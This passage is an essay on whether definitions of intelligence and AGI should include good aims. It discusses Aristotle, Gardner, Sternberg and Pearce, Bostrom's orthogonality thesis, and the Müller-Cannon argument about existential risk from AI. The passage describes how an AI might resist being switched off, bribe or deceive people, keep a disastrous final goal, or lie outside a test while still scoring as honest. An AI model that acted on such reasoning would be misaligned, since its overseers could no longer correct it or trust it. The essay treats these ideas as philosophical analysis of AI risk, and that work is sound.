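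These disagreements are mostly about what to measure. Bach and Agüera y Arcas could accept all of Astra's scores and still give opposite answers. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test for it. He may be right, but people who announce AGI can still say which test they have in mind.

### Where honesty and good aims come in

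None of these definitions requires an AGI to care about anyone or to be honest when it could gain by lying. Each company or research team addresses care and honesty outside its definition.

In its charter, OpenAI promises to use its influence over AGI for everyone's benefit, to do the research needed to make AGI safe, and to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. These promises would be unnecessary if AGI were beneficial by definition. Honesty can still enter the definition indirectly, through the value of the work, because employers pay more for a bookkeeper they can trust. But a bookkeeping system that helped its owner cheat the tax office could also be worth a lot of money.

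Hendrycks and colleagues include some social understanding: recognising emotions in faces, knowing how people are likely to feel, and working out what others believe, all of which a con artist also needs. They also give four of the 100 marks for not making things up. In one example, a tester asks how Napoleon won his South African campaign, and the right answer is that he never fought one. They class an invented answer as a failure of memory, so a system that knew the truth and lied about it outside the test would keep all four marks.

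They also define dangerous systems separately. "Pandemic AI" can engineer and produce pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and "Cyberwarfare AI" can attack power grids and other critical infrastructure. Either could appear before or after AGI. These definitions also describe abilities, so a system could meet them without ever harming anyone.

Burnell and colleagues distinguish most explicitly between what a system can do and what it tends to do. They put alignment with human values in the second category, "system propensities", and consider it critical for deciding whether to deploy a system. They list deception and persuasion under social skills, noting that each could be a harmful capability in some contexts. A system that could not mislead anyone would therefore have a small gap in its profile. This is consistent, because a novelist or a poker player has to be able to deceive, and an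 evaluator who is worried about deception needs to know whether the system is capable of it.

Geudens (2026), in *AGI is missing two kinds of intelligence*, wants the definition of AGI to cover goals. He argues that a system isn't general if it can revise its plans but not the goals and values its makers gave it. He calls the missing ability "normative generality" and says it includes recognising when a goal is incoherent, destructive or not worth pursuing. A system with this ability could reject a kind goal as well as a cruel one. To rule that out, Geudens would have to say which goals are worth pursuing, and he admits that people are far from agreeing on the basic questions of morality.

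### Is a capability threshold neutral?

A definition that leaves morality out can still depend on values. Stephen Cave, a philosopher at Cambridge, argued in 2020 that intelligence has never been a neutral idea, because people have long used it to justify some groups ruling others, including in colonial empires. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, object to presenting AGI as a purely technical target, since someone has to decide which abilities are worth building. They also discuss Attard-Frost's definition of intelligence as "value-dependent cognitive performance", in which the people who measure intelligence help determine what counts as intelligent.

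Such decisions are easy to find in the AGI definitions. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, so writing casino advertisements counts because someone pays for it. The kind of care that a daughter gives her father for free doesn't count, unless we value it at what a paid carer would charge.

Hendrycks and colleagues give speed as much weight as reasoning, but acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable and that their examples are specific to English. Without speed, GPT-5 would have scored 60 percent instead of 57. The weights don't affect the threshold, because a system needs full marks on every ability to reach 100 percent. The threshold depends instead on the list of abilities, which includes musical judgement but not the ability to comfort someone.

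A defender can accept all this and still want to keep morality out of the threshold. Choosing to measure office work is a value judgement, but people with very different values can then agree on whether a machine does it well. If AGI also had to have good aims, they would have to agree on which aims are good before they could agree on whether a machine qualifies. The requirement would also make AGI harder to regulate. If a law imposed strict safety rules on AGI and defined it as both highly capable and benevolent, a company that built an equally capable but malicious system could argue that the rules didn't apply.

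This seems to me a good reason to keep benevolence out of a legal trigger, even though the choice of abilities wasn't neutral. It is a much weaker defence of AGI as a goal. A legal trigger doesn't need to distinguish benevolent systems from others. But when a company makes "most economically valuable work" its target, the choice of paid work helps determine what thousands of engineers try to build, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are right to ask who made that choice and for whose benefit.

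## Why do many definitions leave moral values out?

Writers separated ability from good aims long before anyone tried to build an intelligent machine. Aristotle did so in the fourth century BC, in Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, and modern arguments still follow his distinction fairly closely.

### Aristotle on cleverness and practical wisdom

Aristotle describes cleverness as the ability to do whatever leads to "the mark we have set before ourselves" and to hit it. He says it deserves praise if the goal is noble but is "mere smartness" if the goal is bad, or "ruthless" in a more modern translation of *Book 6*. Cleverness in this sense is very close to intelligence under a goal-achievement definition.

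Practical wisdom requires both cleverness and good character. It needs cleverness because good instincts achieve little without reason. Aristotle compares a person who has only good instincts to a strong body that stumbles badly because it can't see. Practical wisdom also needs good character because reasoning about what to do starts from a premise about what is best. Aristotle thinks that only a good person sees this premise correctly, because wickedness misleads people about what is best. He concludes that nobody can be practically wise without being good.

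Suppose the treasurer of a charity plans to embezzle its funds, and the plan works. Aristotle accepts that a clever bad man like this has deliberated correctly in one sense, since he got what he set out to get, but says he has also got "a great evil" for himself. Aristotle therefore distinguishes deliberating well toward a particular end from deliberating well without qualification, which also requires the right end.

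Both sides of the modern dispute can cite Aristotle. A defender of value-neutral definitions can equate intelligence with cleverness and leave good ends to wisdom. But Aristotle also thinks the treasurer is mistaken about what is best. If he is right, choosing bad ends is partly a failure of understanding, and it is odd for a definition of intelligence to ignore that kind of mistake.

### Burt's reasons for excluding character

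Cyril Burt, who called intelligence intellectual and not emotional or moral, had practical reasons for excluding morality. In 1920 he was psychologist to the London County Council. The Mental Deficiency Act of 1913 allowed officials to certify people as mentally defective, and it recognised a category called "moral imbecility". In *The Definition and Diagnosis of Mental Deficiency*, Burt (1920) thought that counting a defect of character as a mental defect was sound in theory but dangerous in practice.

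He wrote that trustworthy tests of character were "almost non-existent", and he thought that people whose difficulties were purely moral or temperamental needed different treatment, in separate institutions. He therefore urged his colleagues to be very reluctant to certify anyone whose intelligence was normal or nearly normal. This seems wise, since a wrong diagnosis can put someone in an institution.

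Burt also argued that the law required a defect to be inborn or at least permanent, whereas morality consists largely of habits and sentiments that people pick up from those around them. This is a reason to keep morality out of intelligence only if intelligence is inborn, as Burt firmly believed. In *Intelligence and Heredity* (Burt, 1969), he defined intelligence as an innate, general and cognitive factor, and traced the separation of intellect from motivation to Francis Galton's work a century earlier. He would happily give up the name "intelligence" if most people used the word differently, but wrote, "I most stubbornly refuse to abandon the concept."

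Burt's evidence that intelligence is inherited is now discredited. *Differing Views of Human Intelligence* (Chitty, 2011) reports that Burt's official biographer, Leslie Hearnshaw, concluded that Burt eventually fabricated data to support this claim. Burt's points about testing and treatment don't depend on those data.

He admitted that the division between intellect and character "is not rigid or complete". A child with dull and lethargic emotions, for example, will look less able even on a test designed to measure only intelligence. In the 1950s the psychologist Alice Heim argued that intelligence can't be separated from the rest of mental activity at all. She may be right about how the mind works, but we can still describe one aspect of it, just as we can measure how fast a runner is without considering whether she is kind, even though her mood affects her times.

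### Gardner's refusal to add a moral intelligence

Howard Gardner uses the word "intelligence" more broadly than most psychologists. In his theory of multiple intelligences, people have several separate ones, including linguistic, bodily-kinesthetic (skill in using the body) and interpersonal (skill in understanding other people). But in an interview with Salon (2000), he explained why he doubts that there is a moral intelligence.

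Howard Gardner leaves moral values out of his definition mainly because the same ability can serve opposite ends. In *Intertwining Multiple Intelligences and Good Work*, on the website Multiple Intelligences Oasis, he calls the intelligences "morally and ethically neutral". Goethe used his mastery of German to write great poetry, and Joseph Goebbels used his to write vile propaganda. Nelson Mandela and Slobodan Milosevic both knew how to move people, but Mandela inspired his fellow citizens while Milosevic stirred up ethnic hatred.

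Gardner disagrees on this point with his friend Daniel Goleman, who is known for the idea of emotional intelligence. In *Using Our Intelligences for Good, Not Bad*, on the same website, Gardner complains that Goleman mixes description with prescription by treating emotional intelligence as using one's skill with people in a positive way. In his essay *Who Owns Intelligence?*, Gardner insists that being sensitive to emotions is different from being good, since a sensitive person may still "manipulate, deceive, or create hatred".

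Blomberg (2005) objects that leaving morality out severely limits the value of Gardner's theory. Gardner had presented it as a new definition of human nature, and Blomberg thinks any such definition has implications for how people ought to live. This is a fair objection to Gardner's claim about human nature, since an account that left out conscience would be missing a great deal. But Gardner could include conscience in the account without counting it as an intelligence.

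### Stanovich on inflating the word

Keith Stanovich thinks Gardner and Sternberg have already broadened the concept of intelligence too much. He takes Gardner's "bodily-kinesthetic intelligence" to mean little more than being good at using one's body, and thinks the word "intelligence" adds only status. He calls this inflating the concept and sees no need for it, because English already has words such as "wisdom", "rationality", "creativity" and "open-mindedness".

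He also expects broadening the concept to backfire. Theorists who do this usually want people to care less about IQ. But after a century of testing, most people associate the word "intelligence" with IQ, so raising the word's prestige also raises IQ's. A school that tells parents kindness is a form of intelligence may mainly persuade them that intelligence is what matters most. Using one name for several things also suggests that they go together, which is the opposite of what Gardner believes about his intelligences.

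This is a good argument against calling every admirable quality an intelligence, but it doesn't support defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. Stanovich would also keep that ability out of intelligence, because it already has a name, instrumental rationality. Anyone who accepts his argument in full has to reject Legg and Hutter's definition along with Gardner's.

Stanovich also believes that people value what they measure. A school that measures only IQ may neglect wisdom, even if psychologists carefully distinguish wisdom from intelligence. He helped build a separate test of rationality, but a test of wisdom would be harder to make because the examiners would first have to agree on which aims are wise.

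### How good are these reasons?

Gardner's examples show that people need a way to describe skill used for bad ends. A detective who assumes that a murderer must be stupid will look for the wrong mistakes, and voters who mistake a politician's eloquence for decency may regret their choice. But Stanovich's point about existing vocabulary also helps defenders of a broad definition, because English already has words for this kind of skill, such as "clever", "cunning" and "shrewd". They can call Goebbels cunning and keep "intelligent" for people who use their minds well.

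A broad definition could also treat good aims as one component of intelligence. Goebbels would then still be intelligent, but less so than if he had been decent. By the same definition, if the man who swindled the lonely widower repented one night and gave the savings back, he would become more intelligent, even if he reasoned no better than the day before and knew nothing new. It seems more natural to say that he would become a better man. He may have repented because he finally understood how much harm he did, but he may also have understood it all along and only now begun to care.

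Burt's point about measurement is still strong. An ability test asks people to do their best, and nobody can fake solving a hard puzzle, but kindness is easier to fake. The swindler knows what compassionate people say, so he could give perfect answers to a questionnaire about compassion. To find out what he really wants, an examiner would have to watch him when he thinks nobody is looking.

That is a reason to test abilities and aims separately, and perhaps to start with abilities. It is a weaker reason to leave aims out of a definition. Nobody can calculate Legg and Hutter's measure either, and they reply that a definition doesn't also have to be a test. An author who includes wise aims in a definition can give the same reply.

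The best argument for leaving moral values out is that a term of praise can hide disagreements about what is good. Suppose two colleagues assess a lawyer who defends tobacco companies. They agree about her memory, her judgement of juries and how quickly she finds the flaw in an argument, but one thinks everyone deserves a defence and the other thinks she helps to kill people. If intelligence includes good aims, they will disagree about how intelligent she is, and readers of their reports won't know whether they disagree about her abilities or about the ethics of her work. With a neutral definition, they can agree about her intelligence and discuss the ethics separately. This argument doesn't depend on how good our tests are or on what other words English has.

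But people will keep using "intelligence" as a term of praise, however it is defined. Burt excluded morality from intelligence, yet Chitty describes him as determined that able people should have the positions of authority that their intelligence merited. A score thus became a qualification for power even though it didn't measure anyone's aims. A neutral definition is safe only if the people who use it remember that it leaves out moral values.

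### Bostrom's definition and the orthogonality thesis

Nick Bostrom had a different reason for wanting a neutral concept. He wanted to predict what very capable machines would do. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) uses "intelligence" to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general".

Bostrom warns against assuming that other minds share our motives, and borrows an example from Yudkowsky. The covers of old science-fiction magazines sometimes showed a monstrous alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist apparently assumed that any creature would find her attractive, though a giant insect has no reason to be attracted to human beings. Bostrom thinks an artificial mind could be even stranger than such an alien. Its only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on a particular island or to make as many paperclips as possible.

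Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the two axes of a graph. If one axis shows how intelligent an agent is and the other what it wants, an agent could exist at almost every point. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

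Part of this follows from his definition. If intelligence is skill at finding means to ends, we can describe an agent as brilliant and interested only in paperclips without contradiction. But a definition can't show that such an agent could exist. For example, the definition of height doesn't mention weight, so we can also describe a two-metre man who weighs ten kilograms without contradiction, even though no such man could live.

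In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong tries to fill this gap by arguing that superintelligent agents can have almost any goals. He argues first that such agents are possible in theory, using examples such as AIXI, and then that they are physically possible. AIXI and the version of it that avoids reward are equally skilled but have opposite aims. Simple planning software also supports his argument, since a route planner will direct a driver to a hospital or to a bank he intends to rob. It is less clear that a mind could end up with any combination of goals and skills if it acquires them together, as a child does.

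Another gap is that a sufficiently intelligent agent might learn that cruelty is wrong, and perhaps nobody can fully believe this without being motivated by it. John Danaher calls this the motivating belief objection in his review of Bostrom's argument, which appears in *Superintelligence 9*. The philosopher David Hume held that beliefs never motivate anyone without a desire. If he was right, the objection fails, but Bostrom doesn't want to rely on Hume and offers three other answers.

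One of Bostrom's answers is that an agent might have a desire strong enough to override whatever its moral beliefs make it want. This is plausible, since people often do what they believe is wrong. Another is that an agent could be highly intelligent without acquiring the moral beliefs at all. Danaher had assumed that better planners tend to have truer beliefs, which is surely right for beliefs about the world. A machine that deals with people will certainly need to know what they consider wrong. But that is knowledge about people, and a machine could have it without believing that anything is wrong. Bostrom's remaining answer, that an artificial mind might be too alien to have beliefs or desires in our sense, is weaker, because anything that plans must have something that works like a desire, or it would have nothing to plan for.

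Bostrom also discusses a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the usual way, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain next Wednesday, and when Tuesday comes he suffers like anyone else. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but holds that the man could still be highly intelligent, since he might plan very well around this preference. This conclusion depends on Bostrom's definition of intelligence, which leaves out whatever ability the man lacks and assigns it to "rationality" instead.

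Even if the thesis is true, it doesn't establish how likely any particular goal is. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that writers defend the modest claim that a dangerous combination is possible, then treat it as evidence that hostile AI is likely. This criticism is reasonable, because the goals of real machines will depend on how people build them, which the thesis doesn't cover.

### Müller and Cannon's objection

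The thesis is one of two premises in a well-known argument that AI could destroy humanity. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, set the argument out as follows:

1. People may well build a superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

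They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise is about general intelligence, the whole range of human mental abilities. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as something that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest. The second premise is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. An argument is invalid if its key word changes meaning between premises. For example, feathers are light, and light things aren't dark, but it doesn't follow that there are no black feathers.

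Suppose we use the general meaning throughout. People can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them. Someone brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could come to wonder whether counting them was worth a lifetime. If a superintelligence can do whatever we can, only better, it should be able to wonder about this too. Müller and Cannon conclude that the second premise would then need substantial new arguments.

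Suppose instead that we use the instrumental meaning throughout. We already have programs that play Go far better than any human, and they threaten no one because they deal only with the game. To become dangerous, such a program would have to reason about the world outside the game and realise, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon see no good reason why it should stop there. If it can work out that killing everyone would improve its chances of winning, it should also be able to consider that "Some things are more important than me winning at Go."

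Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders. The general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. The example illustrates taking a wider view well, but it falls short of what they need, because the general never asks whether the war is worth winning. She changes her intermediate goals to serve a fixed final goal.

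### Is reflecting on goals a cognitive skill?

The case for treating reflection on final goals as part of intelligence is stronger. A father may want his daughter to be independent and also want her to follow all his advice. It takes thought to notice that he can't have both, to imagine what each would be like, and to work out which he cares about more. Parfit's man could notice that Tuesdays don't differ from other days in any way that would explain his indifference to them. Intelligent people are good at finding inconsistencies, imagining consequences and spotting arbitrary distinctions in other subjects, so doing these things well probably still counts as intelligence when the subject is a person's own goals.

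However, someone who examines their goals skilfully won't necessarily end up with good ones. A ruthless man who reflects carefully may find that his occasional mercy conflicts with everything else he wants, and stop showing it. If reflection is a cognitive skill, a definition of intelligence should probably include it, as Geudens wants for AGI. That definition would be broader than Bostrom's but still wouldn't require concern for others.

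### Reflecting without being moved to change

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied to Müller and Cannon within months, in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goals, but thinks it would rarely change them.

A machine whose only goal is more paperclips would nearly always keep that goal, even if it could choose to care about ecosystems instead. It would judge the change by the goal it already has, so it would choose whichever option led to more paperclips. People sometimes reason in the same way. A mother would refuse a pill that made her happier but indifferent to her children, because she judges the offer by what she cares about now.

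There are exceptions, in which an agent's existing goal gives it a reason to adopt a new one. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless a paperclip maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser agrees, the more powerful machine will build and maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximiser works out that changing its goal will produce more paperclips, so it makes the change. Bostrom adds that an agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it, or might already have a final goal of becoming more compassionate.

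Häggström also finds an ambiguity in the claim that some thoughts are not "accessible" to the Go program. The program can consider whether killing everyone would be bad even if it made no difference to its games, but it may not conclude that this is true. Greater intelligence makes some conclusions harder to reach because they are false, such as the conclusion that the moon is made of green cheese. Häggström suggests that if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", then the claim about killing everyone is also false, and a superintelligent program would see that.

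But people who call murder bad don't mean that it interferes with the murderer's plans. Häggström anticipates this objection and tries other meanings of "bad", such as breaking the Ten Commandments or causing more suffering than pleasure. The program could agree that killing everyone would be bad in either sense and still not care, because it cares only about Go.

He is less convincing when he explains why people change their goals more readily than his machines would. He suggests that we are confused about what we want, and that the closest human equivalent to the machine's dedication is a drug addict who robs his mother to buy heroin. But many addicts badly want to stop wanting heroin, and reflecting on this doesn't change what they do, so few people would say they have a clear purpose.

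We can also restate the argument without the word "intelligence", so that no word changes its meaning between the premises. Bostrom points out that a system could be powerful enough to strongly influence the world even if it failed to meet some demanding standard of reason. The first premise then becomes that people may build a system that is extremely good at predicting, planning and acting in the areas that bring power, such as science, persuasion and computer security. The second becomes that such a system could have a goal that is disastrous for us and would not give it up merely because it had become so capable.

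This answers the objection that the argument is invalid, but Müller and Cannon can still ask whether the new second premise is true. Perhaps anything able to outwit humanity could also see that it should not. No definition of intelligence can settle that question, because the answer depends on how minds work.

### The moral realist's answer

Häggström's machine judges every proposed goal by the goal it already has. A moral realist, who believes that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks or wants, can object that this assumes the machine has no other standard. If cruelty is wrong in this sense, a mind that understands nearly everything else should come to understand that too, and it may then have a reason to stop being cruel, whether or not stopping helps it make paperclips.

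Häggström concedes that this realist objection could defeat most of his reasoning, and that his defence of stable goals is slightly circular. But he points out that the objection works only if three things are true: there is an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn it, and any such agent that learns it will be moved to act on it. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Philosophers dispute all three parts. Häggström is sceptical of the combination but doesn't rule it out, and he argues that the risk from AI remains as long as the combination might be false.

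Bostrom also argues that a system might plan very well yet lack whatever faculty is needed to understand moral truths, even if those truths exist and motivate everyone who fully understands them. A colour-blind engineer can likewise design an excellent camera. The realist could answer that moral understanding, unlike colour vision, is ordinary reasoning applied to another subject, so a machine that reasons well enough will notice, for example, that its victims' pain is as real as anything it cares about. But the machine could notice this and remain unmoved, so the realist still has to explain why understanding would make it care.

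A machine that followed the true morality might not spare us either. If the true morality required producing as much pleasure as possible, the machine might have strong reasons to replace human beings with something made from the same amount of matter that would feel more pleasure. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments for the view that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't advocate it.

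Under the orthogonality thesis, an agent could keep almost any goal after reflection, while under the Tall Order, every sufficiently intelligent agent ends up with the same goal. Häggström credits Armstrong with observing that the truth could lie in between. Reflection might eliminate many goals and leave a moderate number, some good for us and others terrible.

Aristotle believed that there is a truth about what is best, but his account gives little reason to hope that enough intelligence will reveal it. He thought that bad character keeps a person from seeing the right end, and that cleverness does not correct this. If he was right, making a bad person cleverer would only make him better at reaching the wrong end.

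## Which definitions make concern for others part of intelligence?

Under most of the definitions discussed so far, a bad person who gets better at reaching bad ends has become more intelligent. A few authors disagree. Some include serving other people in the definition itself. Others argue that nobody can understand the world accurately without concern for others, or that a mind becomes more intelligent as it comes to care about more.

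### Adaptive intelligence

Robert Sternberg's theory of successful intelligence was about getting what you want from life. He later proposed a more demanding idea, adaptive intelligence, and gave the biological argument for it in *A Theory of Adaptive Intelligence and Its Relation to General Intelligence*. If intelligence is the ability to adapt to the environment, he argues, then behaviour that endangers the species is unintelligent, however well the people responsible do on tests. He compares us with the inhabitants of Krypton, Superman's home planet, who ignored a scientist's warning that the planet was about to explode. Only the scientist's son survived, and Sternberg thinks the others' scores on an intelligence test would be irrelevant.

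For Sternberg, adapting means more than surviving. Cockroaches have survived for roughly 300 million years, but they can do little to change their surroundings. People can change themselves to suit an environment, change the environment to suit themselves, or find a new one. A farmer whose field floods every spring could learn to grow rice, dig a drainage ditch or move uphill.

Humans are far better than other species at changing their environment, and Sternberg thinks they often do it in ways that threaten them. He gives these examples, with figures from 2019 or earlier:

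- Climate change may kill more than a quarter of a million people a year in coming decades, and it contributes to a wave of extinctions that threatens a million species.
- Air pollution contributes to about 4.2 million deaths a year and stunts children's cognitive growth.
- Nuclear weapons killed more than 100,000 people in Hiroshima and nearly as many in Nagasaki, and a future war could kill many more.
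- People were clever enough to create antibiotics, but they are making them ineffective by overusing them.

Sternberg cites research in which general intelligence and scientific literacy poorly predicted people's views on climate change, so higher test scores would not obviously help.

A goal-achievement definition can count only some of these examples as failures. Nobody who takes antibiotics for a cold wants to breed resistant bacteria, so the result is a failure by that person's own standards. The same is true of parents who refuse the measles vaccine to keep a child safe. Measles can also wipe out a child's existing immunity to other diseases, as Sternberg notes in his 2021 book on adaptive intelligence. But the physicists who built the atomic bomb wanted it to explode, and it did, so Sternberg needs a condition on what people aim at to call their work unintelligent.

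### The individual or the species?

Sternberg considers several ways to keep the usual idea of intelligence and still explain why intelligent people endanger their own species. One is that general intelligence has nothing to do with biological adaptation. He replies by asking what else intelligence is for. But an ability that evolved because it was useful is still the same ability when someone uses it badly. Strength, for example, presumably helped our ancestors survive, but a man who injures himself by misusing his strength is still strong.

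Someone could also say that intelligence helps individuals adapt, whatever happens to the species. Sternberg objects that psychologists have no clear idea what individual adaptation is. They measure it by grades, income and supervisors' ratings, which some cultures value much more than others. He asks whether a lawyer who gets murderers off on technicalities is successful, and in what sense.

That is a fair criticism of the usual measures, but Sternberg goes further and calls individual adaptation "a biologically vacuous concept". He writes that evolutionary biologists scarcely pay attention to individuals. This is hard to reconcile with mainstream evolutionary biology, which explains most adaptations by the advantage they give to individuals or their genes. A trait can spread because it helps those who have it, even if it makes the whole species more likely to die out. Biology therefore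 supports using the survival of the species as the standard less than Sternberg claims.

He also finds support in how professionals define intellectual disability. The American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities defines it by limitations in both intellectual functioning and adaptive behaviour, meaning everyday conceptual, social and practical skills. But the association uses "intelligence" only for intellectual functioning, which suggests that adaptive behaviour matters but can have a separate name.

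Another explanation is that greed, narcissism or a lack of wisdom makes intelligent people destructive. Sternberg says this might be largely correct if intelligence means general intelligence. He had tried to account for it by adding wisdom to the analytical, creative and practical skills in his earlier theory. *The Augmented Theory of Successful Intelligence* (Sternberg, 2019) still begins with achieving one's goals in life, but someone who uses the other skills for dark ends now counts as less intelligent.

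Sternberg came to think this solution was only partly successful. Suppose we score each of the four skills out of ten and take the average. A man who designs a weapon that could destroy civilisation might get ten each for analysis, creativity and practical skill, and zero for wisdom, which still gives him a high average of 7.5. To avoid this, Sternberg would have to make wisdom a necessary condition for high intelligence.

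### Wisdom and the common good

Sternberg had been working on wisdom since the 1990s. *Teaching for wisdom* (Sternberg, Reznitskaya and Jarvin, 2007) presents his balance theory, which defines wisdom as using intelligence, creativity and knowledge, guided by values, to achieve a common good. A wise person balances their own interests, other people's interests and those of something larger, such as a city, a country or the natural environment, over both the short and the long term. They also balance adapting to their environment, changing it and leaving it, the same options the farmer with the flooded field had.

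For example, someone offered a teaching job might think first about the salary and the commute. Wisdom also requires thinking about a partner who would have to move, and perhaps about the city's need for people to teach new immigrants. The wise decision could still be to refuse the job. Serving the common good doesn't have to benefit everyone equally, but a person who tries to advance some people's interests at the expense of others' is not being wise.

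Concern for others is therefore part of wisdom by definition, and it separates wisdom from practical intelligence. Evidence-Based Wisdom's *The Balance Theory of Wisdom* (2015) quotes Sternberg saying that a person can use practical intelligence "toward bad or selfish ends". Other researchers put somewhat less weight on selflessness. *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* describes a survey in which experts rated possible parts of wisdom on a nine-point scale. Ethical conduct and a sense of justice and fairness averaged above 8, while altruism and other-centredness averaged between 7 and 8.

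In 2007 Sternberg and his co-authors used the managers of Enron as an example of people who were smart but foolish. Enron was an American energy company that collapsed after a huge accounting fraud. Its managers hid losses in shell companies, enriched themselves at the expense of shareholders and employees, and thought they would get away with it. Their foolishness was partly bad judgement about means, since they were caught, and partly indifference to the people they were cheating.

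By 2021, Sternberg had made the common good part of intelligence itself, defining adaptive intelligence in his book as the use of collective talent in service of the common good. On that definition, Enron's managers were less intelligent as well as unwise, though nobody had learned anything new about them. Sternberg had moved the requirement from wisdom to intelligence. He is free to do so, but the move doesn't by itself show that the managers' minds worked less well than we thought.

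### Can a fully informed mind be cruel?

The philosopher David Pearce gives a reason to think their minds did work less well. He regards indifference to others as a form of ignorance. In *Biointelligence Explosion*, he describes a "full-spectrum superintelligence" that would understand how minds feel from the inside as well as how they behave. He lists six abilities it would need, including the reasoning that IQ tests measure, the ability to take another's perspective, and the ability to tell the important from the trivial. The list does not include concern for others, which Pearce thinks comes with understanding.

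Pearce (2019), in *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, argues that knowledge of another's suffering comes in degrees. Someone could know every fact about nerves and pain signals, and predict exactly when a victim will scream, without representing what the pain is like. This is Pearce's answer to the objection that some sociopaths do well on IQ tests and know that their victims suffer, but don't care.

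Pearce illustrates fuller knowledge with mirror-touch synaesthesia, an uncommon condition in which a person may feel a stab of pain when you cut your hand. He argues that anyone who felt all other beings' pain as their own could not hurt them wantonly. Most of us can't feel others' pain this way, and he thinks we therefore misunderstand the world, which each of us experiences as if it centred on ourselves. Qualia Computing's *Empathetic Super-Intelligence* (2016) quotes his view that a being that does not grasp that others are equally real is "in a fundamental sense ignorant".

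This is partly right. A manager who has never been short of money may fail to see why paying staff a week late matters so much. But suppose the man who swindles the lonely widower has also lost his wife. He knows grief and loneliness from experience, and that knowledge helps him swindle the widower.

Pearce could reply that remembering one's own grief is not the same as feeling this widower's grief now. If the swindler felt it, he would certainly want it to stop. He could comfort the widower, but he could also walk away, just as someone who felt every patient's pain might avoid hospitals. People also accept their own pain for a goal, as marathon runners do, and a mind that felt everyone's pain might accept some of it for the same reason. Pearce rules out wanton cruelty, but not cruelty that serves a purpose.

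G Gordon Worley III raised a different problem in a comment on Pearce's argument. Humans may understand others by reusing the machinery they use to understand themselves, but a superintelligence might not. A chess program, for instance, can predict a nervous opponent's reply without feeling nervous. Another commenter answered that an unfeeling AI could take over the world but would not be "full-spectrum", because it would not understand every point of view.

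This reply protects Pearce's conclusion by making the understanding part of the definition. Pearce can hardly object, since he calls intelligence a folk concept and says any attempt to define it amounts to a stipulation. But the conclusion then gives no assurance that powerful machines in general will care about others. Pearce himself describes an unfeeling robot that, depending on its program, might fill the universe with bliss or misery without understanding the difference.

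### Care as the driver of intelligence

Pearce holds that understanding leads to care. Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues (2022), in *Biology, Buddhism, and AI*, argue that care also drives intelligence. They start from the idea that intelligent systems reach goals despite changing circumstances. They call the gap between a system's current state and its best state "stress", and define care as concern for relieving stress. Intelligence is then the degree to which a system can identify and seek that relief.

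Care in this sense doesn't have to be about anyone else. A bacterium short of sugar that swims towards more is relieving its own stress. So far the definition is close to a goal-achievement definition, where "care" means having goals.

Doctor and colleagues compare beings by how far their concern extends in space and time, a range they call a cognitive light cone. A bacterium deals with the sugar around it. A dog can care about much more, but probably not about something that will happen 100 miles away in two months. People can work for things that will happen after they die. A being can also care about things it cannot bring about, as when a chess player hopes for a checkmate that requires pieces she has already lost.

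The argument that concern can spread from oneself to others begins with cells. Channels called gap junctions let chemical signals pass directly between some neighbouring cells. When an injury makes calcium surge in one cell, the calcium can spread to its neighbours. Nothing about the calcium shows where it came from, so each cell responds as if the injury were its own. In the paper's account, the cells are as selfish as before, but the self they serve is larger. Together they can pursue goals that no single cell could represent, such as building a hand with the right number of fingers. If the connections break down, cells may go back to treating the rest of the body as their surroundings, which can result in cancer.

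Doctor and colleagues think something similar can happen to people. Someone who treats others' stress as a problem to solve takes on more problems, and more complicated ones, and so has to become more intelligent. Their ideal is the Bodhisattva, a figure in Buddhism who vows to achieve awakening for the sake of all sentient beings. The vow extends a person's concern to every being throughout space and time.

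But someone can care about more without being better at helping. A ten-year-old who sincerely vows to end all suffering cares about more than an experienced nurse who worries only about her ward, but the nurse is much better at relieving suffering. Doctor and colleagues accept that what a new Bodhisattva can do in practice stays as limited as before. They expect the vow to start a process in which care and intelligence increase each other. That is a prediction about how minds develop, and it could be wrong for some minds.

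They also consider whether an evil being could have an equally wide range of concern, for example someone who vows to subjugate everyone in the universe for personal pleasure. They answer that this person's wishes are narrower than they sound, because one individual's needs are limited and predictable, whereas a Bodhisattva has to learn what every being needs.

Māra, sometimes called the Buddhist devil, is a harder case. He wants nothing for himself and aims only to prevent every being from awakening. Doctor and colleagues suggest that he merely wants to keep things as they are, which takes less measuring and changing than helping everyone to flourish. This seems too quick, because a jailer with a thousand ingenious prisoners also wants nothing to change, yet he has to discover every tunnel and forged pass. A devil could also devise a new torment for each victim and keep improving it forever.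 An agent can therefore attend to a great deal, and so have a wide range of concern, without meaning well.

### Emotional, social and moral intelligence

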